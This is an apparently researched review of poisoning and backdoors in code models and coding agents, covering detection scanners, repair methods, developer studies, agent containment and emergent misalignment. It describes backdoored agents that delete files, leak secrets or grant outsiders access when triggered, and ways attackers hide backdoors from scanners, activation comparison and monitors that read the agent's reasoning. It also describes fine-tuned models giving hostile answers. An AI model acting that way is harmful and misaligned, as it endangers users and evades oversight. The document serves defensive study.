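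Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found no public evidence, as of July, that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. The article compares the problem to one that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. Thompson had altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program, so that it secretly added a backdoor to programs it compiled, including later versions of itself. Reading the source code would not reveal the backdoor. Similarly, a team can inspect its whole fine-tuning set without learning whether the base model was poisoned. Tools that scan the model's weights are not yet reliable.

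### Does Qwen3-Coder write weaker code for some customers?

In October 2026 the company Hirundo said it had found such a weakness in a popular base model. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes tests of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion weights. Hirundo asked the model to build a web service that stores users' private secrets, and changed only the customer's name between requests. It collected 190 versions for each customer and attacked the working ones with exploits from a public benchmark.

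Apps for "a US defense contractor" were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for "a Chinese defense contractor". Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely to expose all the stored secrets to anyone who logged in. Hirundo then altered the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the gaps disappeared. Hirundo sells this treatment, so it has a commercial interest in showing both that the gaps exist and that the treatment removes them.

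Hirundo attacked working apps, which gives better evidence than a scanner's warning, and ran the model itself, which rules out interference by an online service. But the percentages are relative, so the strength of the evidence depends on the underlying rates. If half of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable, a 19% increase would bring the American contractor's rate to 59.5%. With 190 apps in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time.

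Others reported similar gaps before Hirundo did. Luria cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when a request mentioned Tibet and 19% of the time otherwise. Luria also cites the consultancy Booz Allen, which tested four Chinese coding models and found that three produced more flawed code when the prompt named the US government as the customer. These reports make it less likely that the Qwen result is pure chance.

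Even a solid difference would not show that anyone planted it. Luria calls the earlier findings "early evidence of backdoors", but a model trained to avoid or slant certain political topics might also write worse code when a prompt mentions them, without anyone intending it. The success of Hirundo's treatment is equally consistent with both explanations. The effect is also small compared with those of deliberate backdoors, which often work on most triggered prompts, although a careful saboteur might prefer a weak effect that is easy to deny.

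Running the same test on American and European models, with many more customer names, would show whether the pattern is specific to Chinese models and to China's opponents. Repeating the test after ordinary fine-tuning would be at least as useful for teams that build on Qwen. Hirundo compared the original model with a version it had altered itself, so its results don't show how much of the gap a typical specialised model would inherit.

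## Can a poisoned model be detected or repaired after training?

Some methods can detect a backdoor in a finished model and others can weaken one, but most of the good results are for fixed-string triggers. If the trigger is an ordinary coding situation, a team's best check is probably to compare the model's suggestions in that situation before and after fine-tuning. Repair is harder, and in the most relevant test the repaired models still produced the insecure code for 25% to 55% of prompts.

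### Testing without knowing the trigger

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can't try every possible token sequence. Even with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small by current standards, there are about $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ sequences of five tokens.

An approximate trigger can often set off a backdoor, though. In the Microsoft study *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave poisoned models random parts of a five-token trigger. A single token worked about half the time in the smallest model, which had 270 million weights, while some larger models needed more of the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that quite different words could also set off a backdoor. Even so, random guesses would rarely be close enough to work.

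Attacks that rely on ordinary coding situations are easier to test for, because a team can list the security decisions its programmers make, such as choosing an encryption mode, building a page from a visitor's input or opening a file that a visitor has named. The team writes prompts that stop just before each decision, collects suggestions from the base model and the fine-tuned model, and counts the insecure ones.

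The number of prompts needed to detect an attack depends on how much it raises the rate of flawed code. Suppose the base model produces a flaw for 12.5% of prompts, as CodeGen did with path traversal. About 20 prompts per model would usually reveal an attack that raised this to 55%, but detecting a rise to 17.5% would take about 800 per model. If the base model never produces the flaw, 300 suggestions from the fine-tuned model without the flaw are good evidence that its rate is below 1%.

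If the base model already had the backdoor, both versions will show it, so the team should test an unrelated model too. A higher rate after fine-tuning doesn't prove an attack, since clean files contain careless code. The team also has to repeat the test after any later training, because fine-tuning can itself be the trigger, as *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes.

Some backdoors show up even without the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues recreated the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, with 2024 as the trigger and 2023 in the secure examples. When the prompt gave no year at all, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 did so 70% of the time. A tester who knew nothing about the years would probably have noticed. The researchers then removed the year from the secure examples, and the rates without the trigger fell to about 15% and 10%. (The paper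 gives 85.8% for one Llama model, which is probably a misprint.)

### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues also built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It requires no training and no prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the observations that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and that a trigger changes a model's internal activity in recognisable ways.

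The scanner first gets the model to reproduce some of its training data. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different token-sampling settings to vary the outputs. Poisoned models often output whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

Next, the scanner finds strings that recur in these outputs. It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group and keeps short character sequences that appear in at least a third of that group's outputs. It then joins overlapping sequences. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.

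The scanner cuts the resulting strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

Lower scores are more suspicious. The three terms measure different effects of a trigger:

- **Attention** is the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. In poisoned models, the trigger's tokens mostly influence each other and have little influence on the tokens of the prompt.
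- **Entropy** measures how random the output is. It falls when the trigger makes the model nearly certain of what to write.
- **Divergence** measures how improbable the model's normal answer has become.

Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten most suspicious candidates changes the model's behaviour. For a backdoor with a fixed output, it measures whether the answers to 24 unrelated questions become much more alike. For insecure code, it runs CodeQL on programs the model writes for 20 prompts and raises an alarm if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with flaws.

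### How well the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The trigger made 41 of the 47 models repeat one hateful sentence and the other six write insecure code.

| Backdoor and model | Leaked outputs containing the trigger | Poisoned models found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence, Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence, distilled Qwen (1.5 billion) | 80% | 4 of 6 |
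| Fixed sentence, Phi-4-mini | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence, Phi-4-reasoning | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed sentence, two models from Hugging Face | not given | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code, Phi-4-mini | 42% | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 51% | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 88% of the fixed-sentence backdoors. In three of the five failures, it picked out pieces of the hateful sentence instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the recurring strings. BAIT, an earlier scanner that works only for fixed outputs, found 92% of the poisoned Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama ones.

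None of 13 clean models set off a false alarm in the test for fixed outputs, though one, a Llama 2 model, came close to the threshold. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, which would be far too high for a site that hosts thousands of models.

The paper reports no false-alarm test for insecure code, where chance could matter more. Suppose a clean model writes flawed code 10% of the time and does so for two of the 20 prompts. A harmless candidate would lead to flawed code for five or more prompts, enough for an alarm, about 4% of the time. With ten independent candidates, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 36%. The five correct detections look much stronger than such chance results, since the best candidates led to flawed code for 45% to 90% of prompts.

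A defender also has to specify what kind of behaviour the scanner should check for. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different score weights and a different final test for each of the two backdoors. A defender could run both versions, but neither would catch a model that recommends one company's software library over another's. Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the backdoor produces a fixed output, that insecure code is harder to detect, and that teams should use the scanner alongside other defences.

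For specialised code models, the largest gap is natural triggers, because the study covers only fixed strings. A situation such as building a web page has no fixed string to recover. The leaked text would look like ordinary web code, and putting a piece of it in front of an unrelated prompt would probably not set off the backdoor. The study's conditions also made it easier for the models to memorise their poison, because half of their training examples contained the trigger. In Aghakhani and colleagues' experiments, the share was 0.2%, although they used many near-identical copies, which a model may memorise more easily.

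### Comparing the model with a clean one

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that can find triggers that depend on a prompt's meaning. The method trains a model believed to be clean to copy the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measures how much the two models' activity differs on new prompts. The clean model has learned to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, so the difference should be largest near the trigger.

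One test model had a backdoor that made it quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the method ranked the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter first, about six standard deviations above normal. This could have given a clue to a tester who didn't know about the backdoor. The method ranked relevant prompts well above chance for all eight backdoored models, which had 7 to 9 billion weights.

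None of the eight backdoors produced insecure code suggestions. The test was also made easier because some of the 518 groups covered topics that the researchers had chosen to be close to a trigger. A code team could use its base model as the clean one, but the ordinary prompts must not include the trigger situation, or the clean model would learn to imitate the backdoor too and the difference between the two models would disappear.

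The same study tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on its own backdoor, which is triggered by meaning. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal activity, and succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Removing quiet neurons

Defenders can use fine-pruning to try to repair a model without identifying the trigger. They assume that some neurons, the model's small computing units, mainly serve the backdoor and are therefore mostly inactive on clean data. They run the model on clean files, remove the neurons with the lowest average activity, and retrain the rest on the same files.

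Aghakhani and colleagues tried this on the CodeGen model with 350 million weights, poisoned with the path traversal flaw. They examined 81,920 neurons and removed them in batches of 82 until the model's accuracy on clean code first dropped noticeably, which happened at 4%, or about 3,300 neurons. They then retrained the model on 10,000 clean Python files for up to ten passes. In a second version, ten of the files were poisoned. The table shows how often at least one of ten suggestions contained the payload.

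| | Payload in plain code | Payload in documentation text | Part of payload never shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 80% | 77.5% | 55% |
| Clean files, three passes | 70% | 72.5% | 37.5% |
| Clean files, ten passes | 55% | 52.5% | 25% |
| Ten poisoned files, three passes | 80% | 80% | 55% |
| Ten poisoned files, ten passes | 65% | 67.5% | 25% |

Even the best result, 25%, was twice the original base model's rate. Removing 8% of the neurons gave similar results after retraining. The repair also reduced the models' general ability, lowering the share of HumanEval problems they solved within 50 tries by an average of 1.25 percentage points, or about two problems.

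It is unclear how much the pruning contributed, because the test did not include a run with the same retraining but no pruning. Attacks can fade with further training even without pruning. After ten passes over the original poisoned dataset, with no repair, all three rates were lower than after fine-pruning. The comparison isn't fair, because the ten passes involved far more training, but it suggests that retraining may have caused much of the drop seen after fine-pruning.

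The repair requires 10,000 varied files that are known to be clean, which is a practical problem for a team that could not filter the poison out of its original data. When ten of the files (0.1%) were poisoned, the repair had no effect after three passes.

Researchers may be able to repair models more precisely if they can find the parts that carry a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Switching off certain patterns of internal activity suppressed the behaviour. However, the patterns that best revealed the trigger did not always control the response, and the researchers knew the triggers in advance.

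### Changing the training loss

A team can also make a model less sensitive to poison during training. The usual cross-entropy loss grows without limit as $p$, the probability the model gave to the next token, approaches zero. *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loss called DeCE, which limits the effect of these low-probability tokens by mixing some of the correct answer into the model's prediction before taking the logarithm.

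A simplified version with a fixed mix shows the effect:

$$L = -\log(0.9p + 0.1)$$

This loss cannot exceed 2.3. In the encryption example from Schuster and colleagues, a poisoned file would raise the insecure mode's score by 0.25 instead of 0.96, while the effect of a clean file would barely change. Initially, the poisoned file's effect would be about three times the clean file's, down from more than eleven times. DeCE itself changes the mix as training goes on and sets the target for the correct token slightly below 100%.

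Any loss function of this kind should also make the model slower to learn rare but correct code, such as calls to a company's private library. Many teams fine-tune specifically to teach the model such code.

Yang and colleagues tested models with 125 million to 7 billion weights. With the ordinary loss and 5% of the examples poisoned, the small CodeGen model wrote the attacker's SQL injection for 90% to 98% of Python requests that contained the trigger. With the DeCE loss, they report attack success rates as low as 0%.

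The triggers in these tests were artificial, such as odd letters inserted into the request, so the results may not carry over to natural triggers. Yang and colleagues base their method on the observation that models learn the main patterns in the data before the triggers. In Aghakhani and colleagues' experiments, the attacks were already strong after one pass through the training data and usually weaker after three. *Securing Code Understanding* tested DeCE and other defences on weaknesses that act like backdoors although nobody planted them, and found no consistent benefit.

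*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) looks for tokens whose internal representations change unusually during training and neutralises them. It worked against four attacks on older language models, but it works only if the trigger is made of distinctive tokens.

### Correcting the output token by token

Other defences leave the poisoned model unchanged and alter how the software picks each token. *CleanGen* (2024) uses a second model as a reference and replaces tokens that the suspect model finds much more probable than the reference does. It worked against five attacks, as long as the reference did not have the same backdoor. The base model could be the reference for a specialised code model, but the method might then also replace tokens that the specialised model had correctly learned to prefer in fine-tuning.

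Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, compare two versions of the user's request instead. Their method, SCD, is for Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They expect attackers to hide triggers in words that don't affect what the circuit does, such as "security" in a request for a "security Verilog module". A small model, with 0.6 billion weights, strips out such words. The main model then processes both the full and the stripped request, and the software combines the two sets of scores:

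$$\ell = \ell_{\text{stripped}} + e^{-\beta D}\,(\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{stripped}})$$

$D$ is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of scores, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the defence. When the two sets agree, the combined score comes from the full request. When they differ a lot, as they should if a trigger is active, the combined score moves towards the score for the stripped request.

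In tests with three code models and three attacks, SCD cut the average attack success rate from about 89% to 2.16% on one benchmark and 1.39% on another. The 1.39% figure seems to include results from a stronger setting; at the default of $\beta = 1.5$, the rate is about 2.6%. Having GPT-5 paraphrase the request left the rate at 23.93% on the first benchmark. SCD did not reduce the share of working designs, and a model with 7 billion weights still wrote 512 tokens in about 1.5 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

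SCD would probably not stop the attacks on Python suggestions. If the trigger is the task itself, such as sending a file to a visitor, it remains in the stripped request, so the original and stripped requests lead to the same insecure code. The researchers also tried discarding the whole description and keeping only the circuit's name and connections. No attack succeeded at the default setting, but the share of working designs fell from 45.94% to 17.10%.

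### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers have tested few of these defences against an attacker trying to avoid them. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make it harder to scan, but they did not test this. Yang, Zhou and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks on DeCE.

The SCD paper says that a trigger written as a genuine requirement could survive the stripping, but it did not test such an attack. Its proof that no trigger can shift the scores by more than $1/(\beta e)$, about 0.25 at the default setting, assumes that $D$ is as large as the shift itself. But $D$ is an average over the whole vocabulary, so a shift in a single token's score hardly affects it. If a trigger raised one score by 10 in a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, $D$ would be only 0.026 and SCD would let through 96% of the shift. Real backdoors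 seem to change many scores at once, which may be why SCD did well in the experiments.

Ye and colleagues used rare but equivalent ways of writing code as triggers, which they designed to survive clean-up tools. Rewriting the code in a standard style with a language model disrupted 63.45% of these triggers on average, compared with over 97% of triggers made of inserted code.

Haselhorst and colleagues ran a direct test, but only on the Harry Potter backdoor. Their attacker added a penalty during training that kept the model's internal activity close to a clean model's. In the version that hid the backdoor best, the mildest penalty cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 48% and moved the Harry Potter prompts from first place to 31st out of 518. The strongest cut the success rate to 13% and moved the prompts to 86th.

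They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the backdoor without making it much less effective. An attacker who wants insecure code might accept that trade, because a backdoor that works about half the time could still affect many programs. A tester who read only the ten highest-ranked groups would miss it.

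## How much harm does a poisoned code model do in use?

An insecure suggestion does harm only if a developer accepts it, the flaw gets through review and testing, and an attacker finds the finished program. In a study of poisoned assistants, professional developers accepted most of the insecure code when the tool wrote whole snippets, but much less of it when the tool only completed what they were typing. A poisoned coding agent can skip these steps by running the attacker's command itself, and the damage then depends mainly on what the agent has permission to do.

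### What unpoisoned models already get wrong

Ordinary models also write insecure code, and how often they do so varies greatly between tests. In 2026 tests by Tran and colleagues, the original Qwen2.5-Coder produced each of four common flaws for at most 4.2% of prompts from real programs. In a 2025 study, the older CodeGen2 wrote insecure code about a third of the time. Both tests focus on situations where a flaw is likely, so they overstate the share of flawed code in everyday work. Neither covers the strongest models of late 2026.

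Early figures for vulnerable code were higher. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Pearce and colleagues that gave GitHub Copilot 89 tasks chosen to test for high-risk flaws. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. In early user studies, Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI tool wrote significantly less secure code, while Sandoval and colleagues found no increase in serious security bugs in students' code.

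Poisoning makes one flaw, chosen by the attacker, more common. The attacker can write a single test for that flaw and run it against every program they can reach, whereas someone looking for ordinary mistakes has to search each program for whatever it happens to contain. The advantage is small for a flaw like SQL injection, which attackers already look for with automated tools, and bigger for a rare or disguised flaw.

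The attacker still has to find programs written with the poisoned model. Public web services are easy to probe, but a company's internal tools are not. The targeted attacks of Schuster and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because the attacker knows in advance whose programs to examine.

### Will developers accept the insecure code?

Oh and colleagues recruited 30 developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' programming experience. Twelve worked in security. Ten developers used a poisoned completion tool, which suggested the next piece of code as they typed. Ten used a poisoned generator, which wrote a snippet from a description in English, and ten had no AI tool. Everyone could search the web. The researchers did not tell the developers that the tools were poisoned or that the study was about security, although some of the security specialists sensed that the tasks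 were related to it.

Both tools ran on a CodeGen model with 6.1 billion weights, which the researchers had poisoned with the TrojanPuzzle method. The developers had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database, and look up an internet address by running a system command. The tasks allowed four flaws: a fixed encryption key, the insecure ECB mode, SQL injection and command injection. The table shows how many developers' programs contained each flaw and, in brackets, the share that came from accepting a poisoned suggestion.

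| Flaw | Completion tool | Generator | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 80% (40%) | 100% (90%) | 44% |
| ECB mode | 30% (30%) | 80% (80%) | 11% |
| SQL injection | 80% (30%) | 90% (90%) | 90% |
| Command injection | 50% (30%) | 70% (70%) | 20% |

Across the four flaws, developers using the code generator accepted the poisoned code in 33 of 40 cases, and those using the completion tool did so in 13 of 40. But nine of the ten developers without a tool also wrote an injectable SQL query, so the poisoned generator did not make that flaw more common.

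The study had no group using an unpoisoned AI tool, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the poisoning. An unpoisoned CodeGen model would probably have suggested some of the same flaws. The bracketed figures are better evidence for the narrower claim that developers rarely changed insecure code the generator had written.

Oh and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tools to how people started work. Most completion users first searched the web for an example, and when they pasted in a complete one, the tool made no suggestion. Most generator users asked the tool first, then checked mainly whether the program worked, which it did. Completion users could still accept insecure suggestions. One developer, who had chosen the safe CBC mode, accepted ECB from the tool while trying to fix an unrelated error.

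A survey of 238 people, most of them students, found the opposite pattern in stated trust, with 51% saying they often or always trusted completion tools and 12% saying the same of generators. The laboratory study had different participants, but the contrast suggests that developers' stated trust in a tool is a poor guide to how carefully they check its output.

Security expertise gave no clear protection. Among developers using the generator, the four security specialists accepted 11 of 16 poisoned suggestions across all four flaws, and the six others accepted 22 of 24. Among those using the completion tool, the specialists did worse than the others, accepting 9 of 16 compared with 4 of 24. These groups are far too small to show that expertise hurts. In interviews, most specialists recognised the security issues but said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available.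 Years of programming experience also did not correlate significantly with resistance to the attack.

The laboratory setting may have made the developers less careful than usual. The tasks had nothing to do with their real jobs, and only 17 of the 30 listed Python, the language of the tasks, among the languages they used most. The study also ended when each developer handed in the code, before any colleague or scanner would have checked it.

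### What review and scanning catch

A quiz in the same survey gives some idea of how well people spot such flaws when they look for them. Each participant had to identify the vulnerable lines in two short pieces of code. 41% found a mistake in handling a secret key, 18.5% found one in AES encryption, and 8.4% found both. More than two thirds of the participants had taken a university course in computer security. Professional reviewers would probably do better than students, but they usually read longer changes and don't know in advance that there is a flaw.

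*AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could spot a different attack, in which the attacker alters the prompt on its way to the model. Two experienced developers inspected 35 samples, including the model's reasoning. The attack hid its trigger and the related reasoning in up to 80% of settings, but that figure is very rough because the samples were split into seven groups of five.

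AKRASIA needs no poisoned training data, so checking the fine-tuning set would not stop it. The attacker must, however, be able to intercept the prompt or control a service that rewrites it. The attack worked on six reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with an average success rate of up to 99.34%. In most of the tests with automatic defences, the success rate remained as high as 98.82%. Both figures are best results, not typical ones.

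Scanning code is more dependable than reading it when the flaw is familiar. The flaws in Oh's study were textbook mistakes that scanners have rules for. The disguised payloads of the CodeBreaker attack are harder to detect, since the scanners the attacker had tested them against missed them all.

A rough formula shows how these steps combine:

$$F = N \, s \, a \, (1 - c)$$

The number of flaws that reach users is $F = Nsa(1-c)$, where $N$ is the number of times developers reach the trigger situation, $s$ is the share of those cases in which the model suggests the flaw, $a$ is the share of flawed suggestions that developers accept, and $c$ is the share of accepted flaws that checks catch before release. If developers reach the trigger situation 1,000 times and accept 80% of flawed suggestions, and checks catch 75% of the accepted flaws, a clean model that suggests the flaw 4% of the time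 leads to 8 flaws in released programs, while a poisoned model that suggests it 40% of the time leads to 80.

These numbers are invented, except for the acceptance rate, which is close to the generator users' 33 in 40. The formula also makes scanning look more predictable than it is, because a poisoned model repeats much the same pattern. A scanner could catch nearly all 320 accepted copies if it has a rule for that pattern, but might catch none if it doesn't. Once somebody finds one copy, the team can use the repetition to write a rule and search all its code for the rest.

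### When the model runs the command itself

A coding agent works through a program called a harness, which gives the model a list of its tools, runs the commands the model issues and returns the results. Some harnesses require the user to approve each command. Without that step, a harmful command can take effect before the agent has finished any code for a developer to review.

Boisvert and colleagues measured this kind of attack on customer service agents and web-browsing agents, neither of which wrote code. The attacker wanted the agent to send private information about the user, or the user's goal, to an outside server. The table shows how often this happened for each way of introducing the poison.

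| Where the poison came from | Customer service agent | Web agent |
|---|---|---|
| Altered examples in the fine-tuning set | 97.1% with 100 poisoned examples (2.5%) | 99.1% with 454 (1%) |
| A backdoored base model, later fine-tuned on clean data | over 90% | 100% |
| Instructions planted where the teacher model worked | 100% with 200 (5%) | 91.7% with 1,242 (2.3%) |

For the customer service agent, 40 altered examples had no effect and 80 worked only 1% of the time, but 100 almost always worked. Larger models were no safer. With 5% of the examples poisoned, the attack succeeded about 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion weights and over 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

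The figures for planted instructions may not be due to poisoning alone, because the test repeated the same instructions to the finished agent, and some agents obey such instructions without any poisoning. Without the poisoned training, the instructions worked 17% of the time on the customer service agent and 41% on the web agent. Training on the teacher's mistakes therefore made the agents fail reliably instead of occasionally.

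The poisoned training also improved the agents' performance on their real tasks. In the test with planted instructions, the customer service agent's success rate rose from 22.6% to 43.8%. A team would see a large improvement and have little reason to look for a problem. Filters designed to spot harmful content mostly missed the poisoned examples. The best result was on the web data, where one filter caught 69% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms. About 380 poisoned examples would have remained, more than the 225 at which Boisvert and colleagues first saw any effect.

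Boisvert's test tasks were mostly similar to the training tasks, which probably made the attack easier. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, tested coding agents in unfamiliar surroundings and needed much more poison. They fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, to delete the project's files, leak the user's commands or give an outsider access to the machine when the material they were reading contained a fixed trigger.

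On tasks like those in training, the attacks succeeded 86% to 100% of the time at the two higher poisoning rates. The researchers then put the trigger into five well-known open-source repositories. The attacks never succeeded in these repositories when training included at most one poisoned session for every ten clean ones. They succeeded 33% to 63% of the time with one for every four, and 84% to 95% of the time with one for every two.

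With one poisoned session for every ten clean ones, the dataset had about 240 poisoned sessions, more than the 100 examples that were enough for the customer service agent. With one for every four, it had about 600. The clean part of the dataset stayed at about 2,400 sessions, so the experiment does not show whether the number or the share of poisoned sessions mattered. Either way, an outsider would struggle to get that many poisoned sessions into somebody else's fine-tuning set. An attacker who trains the model privately and then publishes it can easily include that many, and this is the attack Syros and colleagues had in mind.

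A team that downloads such a model might find that it performs well. The initial poisoning lowered scores on ordinary coding tasks, but a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks recovered much of the loss without removing the backdoor. After this training, the smaller model scored 35.6% on a test of terminal work, compared with 31.0% for the original, and attacks on it succeeded 96.2% of the time. The larger model recovered less fully.

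The backdoor also worked in harnesses the attacker had not used in training. When the trigger was present, it succeeded 97% and 91% of the time for the two models in Claude Code, the harness used to build the poison. It succeeded 74% and 77% of the time in Pi, an open-source harness, and 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex. In another experiment, the researchers made the backdoor work only when Claude Code offered a particular tool. It then succeeded 63% and 95% of the time in Claude Code and never in Pi. A team should therefore test a model in the harness its developers will use, with the same tools switched on.

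When the backdoors succeeded, the models' written reasoning mentioned the trigger, so a person or program reading it could notice. However, Syros and colleagues cite other work in which poisoned models produced harmless-looking reasoning. Reading only the agent's final reply would be even less useful, because the reply can describe the completed task without mentioning the extra command.

The November 2026 post by Minnich and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Kerkoporta, covers both poisoned datasets and tampered checkpoints. Kerkoporta supports the concern about checkpoints more strongly than the concern about datasets, because its attacks failed in unfamiliar repositories at the poisoning rates an outsider could more plausibly reach.

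### Containing a model that may be poisoned

Teams can limit the damage without knowing whether a model is poisoned, though the right control depends on the harm. Syros and colleagues recommend running the agent in an isolated environment (sandboxing) and giving it only the access its task requires (least privilege).

| Possible harm | What can limit it |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes or damages files | A disposable copy of the project, with backups the agent cannot reach |
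| The agent sends out secrets | An environment without passwords or keys, and network access only to approved destinations |
| The agent lets an outsider in | A separate machine with no connection to the company's other systems |
| The model writes a flaw into the product | Scanning, testing and review before release |

Isolating the agent does not protect against flawed code in its finished work, because the team then installs that code where real users and data are. Restricting the agent can also make it less useful, since it may need the network to read documentation or install packages.

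There is little direct evidence on how well these controls work against poisoned models. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) found in *Model-as-a-Trojan* that a backdoored agent could leak a secret from a sandbox that had only one network service open, and that limiting the service to approved destinations stopped the leak. Commercial tools are still new. Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* describes Microsoft products that isolate agents on a computer or in the cloud, but they were in early preview and came with no measurements of how well they work against poisoned models.

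A second model can also check each action before the harness runs it. Boisvert and colleagues tried this with three versions of GPT-5. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action by the web agent and raised no false alarms, but it caught none by the customer service agent and flagged 89% of that agent's harmless actions. The full GPT-5 caught 29% of malicious actions by the web agent and 23% by the customer service agent. Customer service work often involves sending data to another service, so the checker has to understand the task to recognise a leak. Restricting the agent to an approved list of destinations is cruder but doesn't rely on that judgement.

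It is probably safest to let the agent propose code changes but not release them. A scanner can check every change, and a person can read those that touch passwords, encryption, database queries or system commands. These checks should run where the agent can't alter them, because an agent that can edit the build settings could switch off the scanner.

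## Can insecure code in the training data change behaviour outside coding?

It can in some models. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe experiments they first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned models on only insecure code, and the models then sometimes gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers have reproduced it in some models and failed to reproduce it in others, and they disagree about its cause. Emergent misalignment usually requires a much larger share of bad examples than a backdoor does, unless the later questions resemble the training code.

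### The experiment and its controls

The training set had 6,000 coding tasks, adapted from those in *Sleeper Agents*. In each one, a user asked for ordinary help and received code with a security flaw and no warning about it. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code for over 80% of new tasks.

Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, harmlessness) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The fine-tuned model gave such answers 20% of the time and the original never did. One answer said that AI should enslave humans, and another suggested that a user tired of her husband should hire a killer. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to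 zero for weaker models.

The 20% figure probably overstates how common the behaviour is, because the team picked the eight questions for their interesting answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Three control groups help identify the cause. Models trained on secure answers to the same tasks did not become hostile, and neither did models trained on the same insecure answers to users who had asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class. A third group, trained to comply with harmful requests, did so but gave few hostile answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code models mostly still refused harmful requests. Betley and colleagues infer that the change depends on the intent the flawed code implies as well as on the code itself.

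Later tests showed that models trained on the teaching control can also give misaligned answers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version, placing each question inside a note about preparing class materials. The models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o barely showed the effect (0.3%).

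Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehaved only when a trigger, such as a particular word, appeared in the user's message. Even without a planted trigger, asking for the answer as a Python string raised the rate of misbehaviour in every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed unaffected.

### The leading account: a general trait

Suppose a model treats each answer as having a 99% chance of coming from a careful assistant and a 1% chance of coming from a malicious one. The careful assistant writes insecure code 5% of the time and the malicious one 90%. The model then gives insecure code a probability of about 6%, for a loss of 2.8. Training can cut the loss to about 0.7 by raising the careful assistant's rate of insecure code to 47%, which would affect only code. Raising the malicious assistant's share to 50% would cut the loss equally, but would also affect answers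 about husbands and world government.

These numbers are invented, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports a similar choice in real models. Models can learn the narrow task alone, but the general solution is more stable and more efficient. The paper also describes a survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment.

The best evidence for a general trait comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad answers and tested each by steering, which means artificially strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs.

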